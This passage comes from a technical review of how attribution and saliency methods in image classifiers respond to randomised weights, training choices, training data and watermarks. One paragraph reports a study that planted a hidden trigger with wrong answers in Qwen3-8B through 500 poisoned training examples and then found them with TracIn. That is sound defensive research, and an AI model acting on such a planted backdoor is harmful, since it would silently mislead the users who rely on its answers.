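*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) had already used this idea with objects pasted onto scenes. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene, with accuracies of 91.1% and 94.0% on the same kind of composite. The object network was 93.1% accurate when the scene was removed, and the scene network was 95.5% accurate when the object was removed. When only the irrelevant part was left, their accuracies fell to 9.7% and 9.8%, about the level of guessing. These checks confirm,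 before anyone looks at a saliency map, that each network relies on the part it is supposed to use.

The third experiment used photographs from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images. Yona and Greenfeld selected ten classes and divided them into two groups. The first contained acorns, espressos, bananas, ice cream and gondolas, and the second contained woks, cauliflowers, space heaters, payphones and baboons. They joined one photograph from each group in random order and labelled the pair with the class of the object from the first group, so an espresso next to a baboon was labelled as an espresso.

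They took a ResNet18 that recognised ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained it further on these pairs. It reached a test accuracy of about 0.77, where guessing would give 0.2. In the examples, both methods' maps of this network highlight only the espresso. The maps highlight both photographs for a random ResNet18 and for the network before this further training.

Yona and Greenfeld present only pictures, without similarity scores, so readers have to judge the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Readers also can't tell how often the maps differ in this way or by how much. Still, one clear example is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the network. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that doesn't respond to it. But they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate existing methods,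 since both methods they tested meet it on the new tasks, and they suggest comparing methods separately on each task.

Later researchers mostly took this as a warning about ranking methods. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), on networks for time series, still uses the cascading test but cautions against comparing methods by it alone. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, takes a failure as evidence that, for that particular method and task, the architecture's built-in preferences are strong enough for even a random network to produce something that looks like an explanation.

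Results on text also differ from results on images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, integrated gradients for photographs kept much of the picture's structure after the researchers randomised the model's weights. For BERT, a language model trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the scores became dissimilar to the originals as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer. But this comparison changes more than the task. BERT represents each word as a long vector, and the researchers summed the scores over its entries, so positive and negative values largely cancelled. They attribute the difference to this summing and to the vectors' lack of the visible structure found in images.

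### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel had already given a reason, unrelated to the training task, to expect guided backpropagation to fail. They analyse a network with one convolutional layer of N random filters, a ReLU and random output weights.

For an image patch y, a filter w is active if w·y > 0. The gradient with respect to the patch is the sum of Vw over the active filters, where V is the weight that connects each filter to the output. Guided backpropagation also drops filters with negative V.

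Suppose all the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation c. The active filters lie on the same side as y. Their components at right angles to y average out to zero, but their components along y are all positive. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average filter is

c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

which points in the direction of the patch. In the gradient, each active filter is multiplied by a V that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average is zero and only noise remains. In guided backpropagation, the multiplier is max(0, V), whose average is c/√(2π). The sum over N filters is then close to

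N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖

This is the patch itself up to a scale factor, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. Putting the patches back together gives approximately the input image. (The division by ‖y‖ keeps a patch's pattern but not its overall brightness.)

The average is accurate only if there are many filters relative to the size of the patch. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand filters. In a fully connected network, each unit covers the whole image, so no realistic number of units is enough. With 70,000 hidden units and an image of 64 × 64 pixels, the recovered picture was still worse than with 64 convolutional filters. Attractive maps therefore depend on the architecture as well as on the extra ReLU in the backward pass.

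This calculation does not involve a training task. It explains why a random network can produce a detailed map of a digit, and the same network would produce an equally detailed map of a halved digit or of an espresso next to a baboon. Whether a trained network's map looks similar depends on how much of the image the network has learned to discard.

Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 keep only part of the image. The first filters respond mainly to edges, so uniform areas disappear, and later convolutional layers remove more patterns. The units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of incoming weights, and guided backpropagation from any of them gives nearly the same map. Every class score combines these units, so the map hardly depends on the class.

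They tested this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for the gradient. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

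### Layers that hardly affect the map

Sixt and colleagues found similar behaviour in several other methods that modify the backward pass, and proved part of it. One common version of LRP passes relevance from each unit to the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer thus multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form C = cγᵀ, which has rank 1. For any vector v from the upper layers,

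Cv = (γ·v) c

so v can change the length and sign of the result but not its direction. Rescaling the map for display then removes the length.

A small matrix shows how quickly this can happen. If every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), the cosine similarity between the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two, and 0.997 after three. The two vectors could stand for evidence about a cat and a dog. In a photograph of both animals, this version of LRP gave almost identical maps for the two classes on VGG-16.

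The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because the extra ReLU makes its backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues therefore refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory but include the method in their measurements. On 200 images, they replaced the relevance in an upper layer with pairs of random vectors, propagated each pair down and compared the results. For guided backpropagation and some other methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. Plain gradients and DeepLIFT don't have this problem. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

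Sixt and colleagues also suggest why few people had noticed. In MNIST, CIFAR (a collection of small photographs) and ImageNet, each image usually contains objects of only one class, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Yona and Greenfeld use the same property of the data to defend guided backpropagation. When each image has only one object, a good method can look insensitive to the network, so standard tasks can't distinguish it from a method that ignores the class.

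Such maps do not ignore every change to the upper layers. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the image-recovery result to related methods, including the version of LRP described above, and to weights drawn from any distribution in which all directions are equally likely. But when they set most of the upper weights of VGG-16 to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. In the fully connected layers, they kept the weights from only 0.25% of the inputs.

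Zheng and colleagues regard this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' explanation. The two accounts may conflict less than this suggests, because Sixt and colleagues had noted that convergence in convolutional layers is slower across different places in the image. Upper layers that pass down relevance at only a few places could still change which regions appear.

Zheng and colleagues also question Binder and colleagues' explanation that maps stay similar after randomisation because of large activations. They computed one map from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations and another from only the smallest tenth of those above zero. For upper layers, the two maps were nearly the same, so large activations are not necessary for maps to stay similar after randomisation.

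The table collects what these experiments found for guided backpropagation on VGG-16.

| Change to the trained network | Guided backpropagation map | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| last layer random | same map | Sixt and colleagues |
| first layer of the last convolutional block and everything below it kept, all later layers random | almost the same map | Nie and colleagues |
| only the first convolutional layer random | blurred | Nie and colleagues |
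| all layers random | nearly the whole image, in fine detail | Nie and colleagues |
| most upper weights set to zero | much of the content lost | Zheng and colleagues |

### Discarding an object and choosing a class

The training task could explain why guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon in the maps of paired photographs, a result that seems to contradict this theory. No baboon ever affects a label in that task, so training can make the network discard baboons in its lower or middle layers, before it does anything specific to a class. The baboon is then missing from the map for every class.

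Suppose that a network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones, and that a method returns the part of the image that φ preserves. With random weights, φ preserves the whole image. After training on the pairs, it preserves only the object from the first group. The maps differ, Λ(x) is not zero, and the method passes Yona and Greenfeld's test. If we then swap the output weights for espresso and banana, the network classifies the espresso as a banana, but the map does not change. An engineer could learn from such a map that the network discards baboons, but not why it classified the image as "banana".

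To detect this, one would need to use pictures with two objects that can each determine a label, such as an espresso next to a banana, and compare one network's maps for the two classes. Each of Yona and Greenfeld's images contains only one object relevant to a given task. Nie and colleagues come closer by comparing random classes, but most of those classes do not appear in the picture, and it is unclear what a correct map for an absent class would look like.

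Yona and Greenfeld also compare the trained network only with networks that differ from it in both their upper and lower layers. Randomising only the upper layers is a different treatment, and it still has almost no effect on guided backpropagation's maps in the networks that Nie, Sixt and their colleagues examined. Both findings can be true of the same method. The second is more serious for debugging, because two networks with the same lower layers can make different decisions about the same picture and still give the same map.

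## 2022–2023: the effect of training choices on attributions and predictions

Randomisation tests compare a trained network with a randomised one that nobody would use in practice. Engineers more often have to choose between trained networks that differ in a setting such as the learning rate. Karimi and colleagues studied how such settings affect both a network's predictions and the attributions meant to explain them. If attributions explain predictions, one might expect a setting that hardly changes a prediction to hardly change its attribution either.

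### Hyperparameters as treatments

The treatment is a single hyperparameter hᵢ, and h₋ᵢ stands for all the others. Let Y(x; a, h₋ᵢ) be the prediction for image x by a network trained with hᵢ = a. The individual treatment effect of changing hᵢ from b to a is

τ(x, h₋ᵢ) = Y(x; a, h₋ᵢ) − Y(x; b, h₋ᵢ)

The effect on the attribution has the same form, with E in place of Y. The effect of the learning rate may depend heavily on the optimiser, so Karimi and colleagues average each hyperparameter's effect over the other hyperparameters.

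One effect is then a short list of class scores and the other a map with hundreds of pixels, which nobody can compare directly. The researchers therefore replace subtraction with a distance based on a kernel. A kernel k(u, v) measures how similar two objects are, and equals the inner product of their representations φ(u) and φ(v) in some feature space. The squared distance between the representations is

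‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖² = k(u, u) + k(v, v) − 2k(u, v)

With a Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), the distance lies between 0 and √2 for both lists and maps. The width σ determines what counts as a large change. Two maps that are σ apart have a kernel distance of 0.89, and two that are 3σ apart have a distance of 1.41, which is almost the maximum. A distance has no sign, so it measures how much a setting changed a map but not in which direction.

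Computing an individual effect exactly requires two networks that differ only in hᵢ. Karimi and colleagues instead used existing networks and assumed exchangeability, which means that the networks with hᵢ = a are representative of how all the networks would have behaved with hᵢ = a. Under this assumption, they could estimate the average effect by comparing the networks with hᵢ = a to those with hᵢ = b, even if no two of them matched on everything else.

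### A collection of 30,000 small networks

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained the networks for *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, to test whether a network's accuracy can be predicted from its weights alone. They trained about 30,000 networks on each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion MNIST, and greyscale versions of CIFAR10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each network has 4,970 weights, spread across three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a final layer that produces the class scores.

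Unterthiner and colleagues drew eight settings independently at random: the optimiser, the learning rate, the penalty on squared weights, the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training), the type and variance of the starting weights, the activation function, and the fraction of the training data used. Drawing them this way justifies the assumption of exchangeability. In the notation e(x, f, P), the last setting counts as a change to the training data D, because a tenth of the images is a different dataset from the full set.

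Each configuration has only one network, so any two networks also differ in their random seed. Karimi and colleagues rounded the continuous settings to a few values each, which leaves 23,040 combinations, or about 1.3 networks per combination. Pairs that match on seven settings and differ on the eighth are therefore scarce. Rounding also makes the treatment less precise, because each rounded learning rate covers a range of actual rates.

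The networks are weak by current standards. The best reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 78% on SVHN, and many did no better than a random or constant guess. Karimi and colleagues divided them into eight groups by accuracy and applied four saliency methods. For comparison, they added a reference called "Identity", which uses the prediction itself as the explanation.

### Shuffling the target of the explanation

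A hyperparameter can change an attribution either through the predicted class or directly through the weights. To separate these paths, Karimi and colleagues shuffle the predictions before passing them to the attribution method as targets, and leave the weights unchanged. The target then no longer depends on the hyperparameter, so any effect of the hyperparameter that remains must be direct.

In an example with two inputs and two classes, network a has the class scores s₁ = x₁ and s₂ = x₂, while network b has s₁ = x₁ and s₂ = 3x₂. For the input (2, 1), network a predicts class 1, whose score has the gradient (1, 0), and network b predicts class 2, whose score has the gradient (0, 3). If the target is fixed at class 1, both gradients are (1, 0), so the direct effect is zero and the whole change comes through the prediction. If the target is fixed at class 2, the gradients are (0, 1) and (0,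 3), so there is a direct effect. Shuffling averages over such cases. The result depends on how often each class serves as a target, so it doesn't split the total effect into two shares determined by the networks alone.

The procedure also defines an effect "through the prediction" narrowly. If a setting doubles every class score, the predicted class stays the same, but the network becomes more confident and every gradient doubles. Shuffling treats this as a direct effect on the map, although most people would say the prediction has changed too.

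### Results that point in different directions

Karimi and colleagues conclude that the relationship between attributions and predictions is far from ideal, and even further from ideal in more accurate networks. This would be a problem for users, because people are likely to deploy the accurate networks.

The more detailed results are harder to reconcile. The main text reports that, for some methods, the correlation between a setting's effect on the prediction and its effect on the attribution rises with accuracy. But an explanation identical to the prediction has a correlation of 1 in every group, so a rising correlation should narrow the gap. Both findings can hold only if they concern different methods or different measures, such as correlation in one case and the effect of shuffling in the other. Two figure captions also describe correlations that fall in the best networks.

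In the abstract of a workshop version, Karimi and colleagues describe a third pattern, which they call odd. The relative direct influence of the prediction on the attribution is higher in the worst networks than in the middling ones, and then decreases in the best. The worst networks are a poor guide in any case, because if a network's scores hardly change with the image, its gradient is close to zero for every class and there is little to explain.

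The finding that training choices often affect predictions and attributions differently is therefore better supported than any particular trend with accuracy. The trend also depends on comparisons within accuracy groups, which raise a problem that random assignment doesn't solve.

### Grouping networks by a result of the treatment

Hyperparameters affect accuracy. Suppose two independent settings, A and B, can each be 0 or 1, and each adds one point to a network's score when it is 1. Among networks that score exactly one point, exactly one of the settings must be 1. A and B are therefore perfectly negatively correlated in this group, although they are independent across the whole collection.

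Now suppose an attribution score equals B and does not depend on A. In the whole collection, its average is 1/2 whether A is 0 or 1, which correctly indicates no effect. Within the group that scores one point, the attribution is 0 when A = 1 and 1 when A = 0, so a researcher would estimate that A has an effect of −1 on the attribution when it has none. If the prediction also depends only on B, the same false effect appears there, and the effects on the two outcomes seem to agree perfectly. Grouping can thus create a relationship between attributions and predictions as well as hide one.

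The distortion is smaller when more settings matter. With n such settings, each as likely to be 0 as 1, the false effect is −1/(n − 1) in every group whose score is between 1 and n − 1. For eight settings, this is about −0.14. Real hyperparameters are neither binary nor additive, so the formula can't be used to estimate the false effect in the actual study.

There is reason to think that the selection is strong, however. When Unterthiner and colleagues tried to predict test accuracy from the eight settings alone, without looking at the weights, their best model explained more than 90% of the variance on every dataset. The learning rate by itself explained less than 4%. Accuracy is therefore close to a function of the settings in combination, and networks with similar accuracy have been selected for particular combinations. (They also discarded networks whose training failed numerically. That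 is selection by outcome too, but it removed at most 13 networks per dataset.)

Comparing only networks that match on the other settings wouldn't fully solve the problem. Two networks that differ only in hᵢ must have similar accuracy to be in the same group, so the comparison leaves out every case in which hᵢ changed accuracy a lot. In the example with A and B, no group contains a matching pair.

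In an appendix, Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that grouping networks by accuracy can lead to Berkson's paradox, an association produced by selection. They have a good practical reason to study the groups, because an average over thousands of networks that barely work is not very informative about the networks people use. The groups are fine for describing how the attributions of accurate networks vary, but differences within a group are not necessarily causal effects of a hyperparameter.

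A different grouping would keep the causal interpretation. For each combination h₋ᵢ, one could average the accuracy over all values of hᵢ and sort the combinations into groups by this average. The groups would then depend only on the other settings, which hᵢ doesn't affect. With 1.3 networks per combination, the averages would have to be estimated with a statistical model of accuracy, which seems feasible because the settings alone give good predictions.

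### Same prediction, different reasons

Even with perfect identification, a large direct effect isn't necessarily evidence against an attribution method, because two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways. In the earlier example of two sensors that always agree, switching from the model x₁ to the model x₂ changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without changing any prediction on real data. A good attribution should show this difference.

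The Identity reference would give the same explanation for both models. It has the ideal relationship with the prediction but contains no information about which sensor matters, so closeness to Identity is a questionable goal for an attribution method. Karimi and colleagues are still right that users who expect attributions to track predictions should know that attributions often don't.

Such differences are common among ordinary networks. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the units switched off by dropout. They used small fully connected networks for three tabular datasets and a ResNet-20 for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. From each pool, they kept the networks whose accuracy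 was close to the best, known as the Rashomon set. They then compared attributions from four methods, but only between networks that predicted the same class for the same input, so the target was the same without any shuffling.

The attributions still differed. On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally agreed least about which features were most important, while on images the source of randomness made less difference to agreement. A larger Rashomon set did not necessarily mean more disagreement in predictions or attributions. Data order and dropout tended to produce many good networks that behaved alike, whereas different starting weights often produced fewer good networks, which disagreed more.

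Apicella and colleagues also select by accuracy, but when only one source of randomness varies, selection can't contrast one source with another the way it did with A and B. They caution that different attributions are evidence that different features are behind a prediction, but don't establish that the networks' internal mechanisms differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. It proposes fixing a list of concepts before training and making every network compute its output from them, so that explanations of different networks at least use the same terms.

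Not every direct effect is a real difference in how networks decide, though. Many classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

which doesn't change if the same number is added to every score. Suppose that s₁ = x₁ and s₂ = 0. Adding 5x₂ to both scores leaves every probability as it was, for every possible input. But the gradient of s₁ changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5), so x₂ now seems to be the most important feature, although it has no effect on any probability. The gradient of the difference s₁ − s₂ is (1, 0) in both cases and avoids the problem.

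Training choices can produce this kind of change. The usual loss for classifiers depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the common part of the scores. If an analyst trains the last layer with plain gradient descent and no penalty, the sum of the weight vectors over all classes stays at its random starting value. A penalty on squared weights shrinks that sum towards zero. The size of the penalty is one of the eight settings in the collection, and part of its direct effect on the maps could come from this shrinkage.

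*How to Probe* (2025) found that, across a range of pre-trained image networks and attribution methods, how researchers trained the classification layer affected the attributions much more than the pre-training method did, even though that layer has less than 10% of the parameters. The softmax example shows one way this can happen. An engineer who compares the attribution maps of two pre-trained networks may therefore be seeing differences between their classification layers.

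A training choice can also improve one property of attributions while making another worse. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. The resulting saliency maps are typically sparser and change less when the input changes slightly, but they can change more under perturbations that preserve the prediction. Adding a block that smooths the network's feature maps made the saliency maps more stable across the datasets and architectures tested. Whether the extra changes were a fault again depends on whether the network had computed the same prediction in a different way.

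### What each intervention holds fixed

The table lists the main ways researchers have changed networks to find out what an attribution depends on. It assumes that the input and the reference data stay the same.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | What a change in the map indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | some or all weights | architecture, any layers left alone | the map depends on those weights |
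| Shuffled labels, new training | labels, and through them the weights | training images, hyperparameters | the map depends on how images and labels were paired |
| Different hyperparameter | one setting, and through it the weights and often the accuracy | training data, unless the setting is the amount of data | the map depends on that choice, through the predicted class or otherwise |
| Different seed | starting weights, order of examples | data and hyperparameters | equally legitimate training runs give different maps |
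| New classification layer | upper weights | pre-trained layers below | the map depends on how the network turns features into classes |
| Removed or reweighted example | one part of the training data, and through it the weights | all other examples, hyperparameters | the map depends on that example |

As with randomisation tests, the effect of changing the seed is a useful baseline for the other rows that involve training. The collection of 30,000 networks can't be used for this comparison, because each configuration appears with only one seed.

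Removing a training example comes closest to the question that people often have in mind when they ask whether an explanation comes from the data. It is also the least well defined. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the influence of an example has no meaning until a researcher specifies three things: the behaviour B to be explained, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. If θ are the parameters of the original model and θₖ those of the model after the intervention on example k, the influence of k on the behaviour for input q is

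I(q, k) = mean of [B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

where the mean covers any randomness in training. Many methods estimate such influences, and they often rank the training examples differently. Researchers usually blame approximation errors, but Li and colleagues show that exact answers can disagree too, because they answer different questions.

They demonstrated this with a logistic regression on Fashion MNIST, a model with a single best solution that they could compute very precisely. They changed the three choices one at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

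| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss and class score | 0.408 |
| Behaviour | loss and lead over the strongest rival class | 0.747 |
| Intervention | removing an example and giving it slightly more weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | removing an example and giving it much more weight | 0.771 |
| Training process | one gradient step and five | 0.957 |
| Training process | one gradient step and finding the new best solution | 0.043 |

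The last result may seem surprising, since both processes start from the same example and the same model. A gradient step moves the parameters in proportion to the example's gradient g. Finding the new optimum after a tiny change in the example's weight moves them in proportion to H⁻¹g, where H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. (Li and colleagues computed the second response with this formula and a small stabilising term.)

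Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, and its behaviour depends equally on both. One training example has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.1). The first example has ten times the influence of the second after one step, but the second has ten times the influence of the first after full optimisation, because the low curvature lets a small gradient move the second parameter a long way.

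The choice of behaviour also matters for language models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science questions, 500 of which contained a hidden trigger and a wrong answer, so that the model learned to answer wrongly whenever the trigger appeared in a certain context. They then searched for these examples with several methods, including TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training. TracIn found the examples much more reliably when they defined the behaviour as the score of the answer token than when they defined it as the average loss over the whole response. The response consisted mostly of an explanation that was the same with and without the trigger.

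To check the result, they removed the tenth of the training examples that TracIn ranked highest by the answer score and trained the model again. The trigger then worked in 5.3% of cases, down from 80.9%. Removing all the poisoned examples directly lowered the figure to 5.0%.

Li and colleagues study predictions, but B can be any number computed from a model, including one taken from an attribution map. For the network that classified people as doctors or nurses, B could be the share of a map's total score that falls on hair. An analyst could then ask which training photographs raise that share. The answer might depend on whether the analyst removes a photograph or gives it more weight, and on whether they continue training the existing network or retrain it from scratch. It might also change if B were the score for "nurse", because a photograph can make the network rely more on hair without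 raising that score.

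## 2022–2026: how much of an attribution comes from the image and how much from training

Most of the experiments so far changed the network and kept the image fixed. They can show that training affects an attribution, but not whether it matters more than the image. To compare the two, a researcher has to vary both and compute an attribution for every combination, which is called a factorial design. For example, two networks and two versions of a photograph, one with a watermark and one without, give four attribution maps.

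Suppose the watermark raises one pixel's value from 0 to 1, a network gives that pixel the weight w, and the attribution A is the weight times the pixel's value. This attribution is exact because removing the watermark lowers the output by A. The variance of A over the four combinations of network and image (with or without the watermark) has three parts: the average effect of adding the watermark, the average difference between the networks, and the interaction, which is large if the watermark's effect differs between the networks. Each part's share of the total variance is written R².

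| Weights in the two networks | Image's share | Network's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 and 0.8 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, one network relies on the watermark and the other ignores it, yet the network's share of the variance is only a third because both networks give the pixel a score of zero whenever the watermark is absent. A third is the largest share the network can have with any pair of non-negative weights. In the second row, both networks rely on the watermark to a similar degree, so almost all the variance comes from the image. Even a perfect attribution method can therefore produce a large share for the image.

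### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine an image classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and this became a prominent example of an attribution exposing a flaw in a model. Clark and colleagues asked whether attribution methods would highlight a watermark even if a model had learned nothing from it.

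They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the set. In the class-dependent version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent logo near the top. In the balanced version, half of each class had the logo, and in the third version no picture did. For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

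They then computed maps for every test photograph with and without the logo. The methods were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages similar products of gradient and input difference at random points), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. They took absolute values and measured the logo's relative importance:

RIW = (average score of the logo's pixels) / (average score of all pixels)

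A value of 1 means the logo's pixels are no more important than the average pixel. The logo covers 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means 24% of the total attribution falls on it.

Clark and colleagues set out five hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Expected relative importance of the logo |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | much higher after class-dependent training than after the other two kinds |
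| Suppression | much higher after balanced training than after training without logos |
| Outliers | high only if the network never saw a logo in training |
| Salience | high whenever the logo is in the test image, whatever the training |
| Null | explained by none of these, or by several together |

The next table gives the networks' AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Its last two columns give the relative importance under integrated gradients, averaged over cats and dogs.

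| Logos in training | AUROC, class-dependent logos | AUROC, balanced logos | AUROC, no logos | RIW, logo present | RIW, logo absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 1.04 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| (edge detector) | – | – | – | 1.69 | 1.06 |

The AUROC of the networks with class-dependent training fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the logo no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had used the logo. Yet integrated gradients gave the logo only slightly more importance in these networks than in those with balanced training, and about as much as an edge detector did. The other methods gave similar results.

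Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the logo explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the training logos were class-dependent or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, meaning brightness or contrast in the test image, mainly drives these attributions, though informativeness and novelty may also contribute.

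### Bright pixels and a black reference

To separate brightness from contrast, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The networks were about as accurate as before, and the edges in the pictures were the same. But under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the logo now lowered its relative importance in all three settings. Under integrated gradients, adding the logo lowered its relative importance in two settings and caused no visible shift in the third. Deconvolution still gave the logo more importance when it was present.

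Clark and colleagues infer that most of the methods respond to raw pixel values. The all-zero reference offers a more specific explanation for integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, as it did for the recoded digits of Kindermans and colleagues. The inversion turns the reference from black to white, and a pale logo differs a lot from black but hardly at all from white. Deconvolution has no reference, which is consistent with its different result. But the explanation is incomplete, because LRP-αβ also uses pixel values and its scores for the logo still rose in at least one setting.

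In their second study, they changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-dependent version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class.

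For four of the five methods, the lightness channel got a larger share of the attribution in brighter pictures and a smaller share in darker ones, however the network was trained. Multiplying by x − x′ with a black reference tends to produce this pattern by itself. Deconvolution, again the exception, gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only in networks that had learned to use lightness as a clue. Clark and colleagues agree that this is what a user would want, although the effect was small.

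### What the variance shares depend on

The figure of 2% to 3% comes from test images with and without the logo combined. As in the one-pixel example, two networks can hardly differ in how they treat a logo that isn't there, so including the images without it lowers the figure. On the images with the logo, the choice between class-dependent and balanced training explains about 9% to 19% of the variance, depending on the method. This is a rough estimate from the published means and standard errors.

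The shares also depend on how strongly the researchers vary each factor. If two factors with two levels each have separate effects a and b on the score, and the remaining variance is s², the share of the first factor is

a² / (a² + b² + 4s²)

For integrated gradients, adding the logo raises relative importance by 0.69 on average across class-dependent and balanced training, and class-dependent training raises it by 0.12 compared with balanced training. Their shares are about 71% and 2%. If a fainter logo raised relative importance by only 0.23 and nothing else changed, its share would fall to about 21% and the share of training would rise to 6%. The association between logo and class could also have been weaker or stronger than 80% against 20%. No combination of opacity and association is the natural one, so the ratio of the two shares is specific to this experiment and not a general property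 of the methods.

The choice of training sets matters even more. When Clark and colleagues compared networks with balanced training to networks trained on pictures without the logo, training explained 10% to 33% of the variance. The attributions therefore do depend on training, but their main failure is that they don't distinguish a logo that indicates the class from one that was merely common in the training pictures.

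The variance analysis used one split of the data and averaged the scores over that split's five networks. The very small p-values therefore show that the differences are consistent across images for these networks. Testing whether five new networks would show the same differences would require comparing the gap between training settings with the variation among networks in the same setting, which averaging removes.

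### Checking whether the output responds to the logo

The networks that never saw a logo in training gave it the highest relative importance. Clark and colleagues count this as evidence for salience, because these networks could not have learned anything about the logo. But the logo does affect their output. Their AUROC was 0.90 without logos, 0.87 with balanced logos and 0.85 with class-dependent ones, though the last figure varied a good deal between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The class-dependent logos were mostly on dogs and lowered AUROC more than the balanced ones, so on average the logo seems to push the output towards "cat". An accurate attribution for such a network should therefore highlight the logo.

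The networks with balanced training are better evidence for salience. Their AUROC was almost the same on all three test sets, yet the logo's relative importance was still well above average. Another possible explanation is that a network subtracts the logo's bright pixels from one another, using some as suppressors, so that large positive and negative contributions cancel. Relative importance is computed from absolute values, which don't cancel, so it can be high even if the logo as a whole leaves the output unchanged.

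One way to decide between the readings is to measure how much the logo changes the output. Let s be a network's "dog" score minus its "cat" score. For each network f and photograph x, one can compute

Δ(f, x) = s(x with logo; f) − s(x; f)

and compare it with the attribution to the logo for the same photograph in different networks. If attributions reflect the network, the logo should get higher scores in networks where Δ is large. If they reflect salience, its scores should be about the same in networks that respond strongly and networks that hardly respond. Clark and colleagues already have 75 suitable networks, but they report AUROC for whole test sets, which doesn't show how each photograph's score changed.

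Integrated gradients could measure Δ directly. If the reference is the same photograph without the logo, every pixel outside the logo gets a score of zero, and by completeness the signed scores inside it add up to Δ. The relative importance would then be useless for comparing networks, because all the attribution would fall on the logo in any network that responds to it, and only the sum would differ.

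### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did check the outputs in an earlier study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They asked whether explanations help an engineer find a misleading clue that she doesn't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

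They measured a network's reliance on such a clue by adding it to images that the network had not assigned to that class. The spurious score is the probability that the prediction then changes to that class. They called a network spurious if the score was above 0.85 for one of the clues, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every clue and class.

Next, they used the SSIM to compare maps with an ideal map that highlights only the clue. The table gives the results for images with a tag. Each cell lists the result for spurious networks first, then for normal ones.

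| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
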